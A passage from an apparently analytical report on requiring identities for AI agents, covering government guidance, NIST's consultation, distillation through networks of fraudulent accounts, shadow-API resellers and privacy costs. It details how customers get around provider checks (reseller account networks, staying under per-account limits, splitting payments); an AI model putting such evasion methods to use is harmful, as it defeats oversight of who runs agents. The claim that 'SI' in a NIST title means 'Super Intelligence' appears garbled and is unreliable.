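Together, these recommendations describe something very close to an identity-checking gateway, but an organisation could follow only some of them. If it only gave every agent a certificate, it could see from its logs which agent did what, but an agent without a certificate might still get through wherever nobody asked for one. The registry rule makes identity a condition of access. To compare the registry with running agents, the organisation also needs a way to find agents that never call the gateway.

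The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote their guidance for developers, vendors and operators of agents. The registry they recommend suits an organisation's own agents better than a model provider's customers. The guidance is also only recommended practice, so it does not by itself require companies to do anything.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project at NIST's cybersecurity centre. Between February and April, they asked for comments on what information an agent's identity needs, whether it should last or change with each task, how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval. They are considering existing standards, including OAuth,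 SPIFFE and MCP, and intend to produce a practical guide with examples built from commercial products.

Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside companies and other organisations, where the operator has more control. They may cover agents from untrusted outside sources later. A model provider that checked every customer would have to deal with those outside agents, so even a finished guide might help it only with honest customers.

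*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk by one of the concept paper's authors, reports more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November, the project was still inviting comments. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the centre has published a summary of the responses and will use them in drafting a project description. "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".

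Some binding rules address related issues. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that they may still not know which system it is. Know-your-customer laws require banks to verify their customers' identities. If an agent logs in to a customer's bank account, the bank can attribute the agent's actions to that customer, but this again identifies only the customer.

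| Document or rule | Force | Separate identity for each agent | Refusal of unregistered agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Advice | Recommended | Recommended |
| NIST concept paper | Request for comments | Asks how to provide one | Not proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Law | No, only notice that a system is AI | No |
| Know-your-customer rules for banks | Law | No, only the customer's identity | No |

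### How customers already get around the checks

Providers have had trouble establishing even who their customers are. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic says that because it doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the laboratories bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

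This is one company's account of its competitors. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three labs had responded publicly by the time it was published. OpenAI has made a similar complaint. According to Just Security, a publication on law and national security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

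Requiring customers to register agents would probably not have stopped these networks, since whoever opened 24,000 accounts could have registered an agent on each. The register would then have listed 24,000 apparently separate agents with modest workloads. The sixteen million exchanges average about 670 per account. The invoice agent makes three model calls per invoice, so it would reach that number after some 220 invoices. The number of exchanges varied widely between accounts and campaigns (Anthropic attributes over 13 million to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek), but an account with average use could look ordinary.

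Anthropic found the networks by looking across accounts for thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill, shared payment methods, and requests with coordinated timing. Document checks could still have made the networks more expensive. OpenAI lets each person use a government ID to verify only one account or organisation. If every account needed such a check, a network of 20,000 accounts would need genuine, borrowed or forged documents for up to 20,000 people, and replacing a banned account would take longer. This might deter a small reseller, though a well-funded laboratory might pay for the documents.

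The network could instead send its traffic through a few registered companies with large accounts. Each ban would then hurt it more, but the provider would have to tell whether a big customer with varied traffic was a reseller or an ordinary software company. In a February post, Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. The post doesn't report any results.

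#### Resold access

Resellers also serve people who aren't trying to copy a model. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models on the reseller's own credentials, get around the provider's regional limits, and don't disclose how they reach the model. In papers from two 2024 AI conferences, they found 92 projects with published code that called language models through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched for these services' addresses elsewhere and identified 17 shadow APIs in 187 research papers.

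Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one service had a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. A model provider that wanted to know whose agent made a call through one of these services would have to ask the operator, who has good reason not to answer because providers' terms forbid resale.

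Eleven of the services ran on open-source software for combining and redistributing access to models, mostly OneAPI and a version derived from it. This software manages keys and routes requests much as a company's gateway does. A provider therefore can't simply block every customer who puts a gateway in front of many users. It would need to know whether those users are the customer's employees and agents or strangers paying for access.

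Some of the resold calls may never reach the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with "fingerprinting", which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. A failed test does not prove which model is answering. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A provider can't register an agent if a reseller sends the agent's calls to someone else's model under the provider's name.

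The researchers attribute the demand to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access. The sample covers academic research, so it is weak evidence of how many agents use resellers. But it suggests that some people with legitimate work will pay an anonymous middleman when they can't get official access. A stricter identity check would deny that access to more people.

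### Privacy, exclusion and the power to refuse

A provider already processes the text of every prompt. Registering a lasting identity for each agent would let the provider connect texts that are now separate and assemble months of one agent's work under its owner's name. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of activity can identify a user even when the ID contains no name. A thief could steal the database that links IDs to accounts, or a government could demand it. Outside services could also record an ID wherever it appeared, as advertisers do with cookies on the web.

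Providers can already trace people without a register. Anthropic says it used request metadata (information about the requests other than their text) to connect the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The same method could expose an employee who was using a model to prepare a complaint about an employer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says reduced anonymity could harm whistleblowing and personal safety, among other things, and concludes that identity binding won't suit every use of agents.

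A credential could show the provider that a real person is responsible for an agent without revealing who that person is. A trusted intermediary would keep the name and release it only under agreed conditions, much as internet service providers hand over customer details in a criminal investigation. The customer's payment details might still reveal the name to the provider.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes disclosing an agent's operator only after something goes wrong. The victim of a harmful agent would send the responsible AI company a description of what the agent did, and the company would trace it to a particular run. The paper's example is the July attack on Hugging Face, which detected and contained the agents but could not tell whose they were from the evidence on its own systems. OpenAI found the connection separately. Agents would not have to reveal their operators to every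 service they visit, but the AI company would still have to keep records that connect calls to accounts, so the scheme would protect operators' privacy mostly from outsiders.

Concealing names from the provider also makes fraud harder to catch. If a provider can't tell that one person owns two accounts, it can't limit each person to one. A "proof of personhood", which shows that an account belongs to a unique human without identifying them, might solve this. But it would not identify the person's agents, and the person could lend it to a reseller.

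Other people would have no acceptable proof of identity. OpenAI accepts IDs only from a list of supported countries and refuses expired documents, scans, mobile driving licences and digital identity cards. Staff cannot override a failed result. These rules make forgery harder, and for now a person who can't meet them loses only some features. Under a universal requirement, someone whose only valid ID is digital could not use the provider's models. Providers could also shut out a company unfairly if they scored customers by traits that happen to correlate with fraud.

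Providers could accept unidentified callers but limit each account to a small number of requests. That would be enough for a student with one agent. But the resellers could get around it, because a network of 20,000 accounts can stay under the limit on each one and still collect millions of answers. The limit protects the provider only if opening many accounts is difficult, so providers would still have to check documents for at least some accounts.

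A universal rule would also give a few companies a great deal of power. A provider that revoked an agent's registration could stop the agent from using its models anywhere, even if the agent's owner and the services it used objected. The provider might also learn from registrations what its customers were building, including customers that compete with it. Governments might use the register to impose rules on particular agents or to find out who owns them.

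Separating the issuer from the provider would reduce these risks. Chan and colleagues mention Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing certificates to websites, as a possible model for issuing IDs to people who run their own AI systems. Several issuers could compete, and a customer rejected by one could try another. But lax issuers would attract customers rejected by strict ones, so somebody would have to audit the issuers, as the TRUSTe case shows. An independent issuer also can't stop a provider from refusing a customer for its own reasons.

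Customers can leave a provider that requires registered identities, which limits the provider's power but also makes the requirement less effective. If only one provider required agent identities, customers who disliked the paperwork could switch to another. If all the major providers did, customers could still move routine work to open-weight models, which are good enough for much of it. The requirement would be most effective for capabilities that customers can't easily get elsewhere, and OpenAI already limits its additional reviews to certain models and features.

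For routine work, the services that agents act on may be better able than the model provider to enforce an ID requirement. The invoice agent's team could replace its model by changing one network address, but the team can't pay suppliers without a bank. If the bank required an agent's ID for large payments, the requirement would apply whichever model the agent used. The agent could still avoid the requirement by splitting a large payment into small ones or by logging in as an employee.
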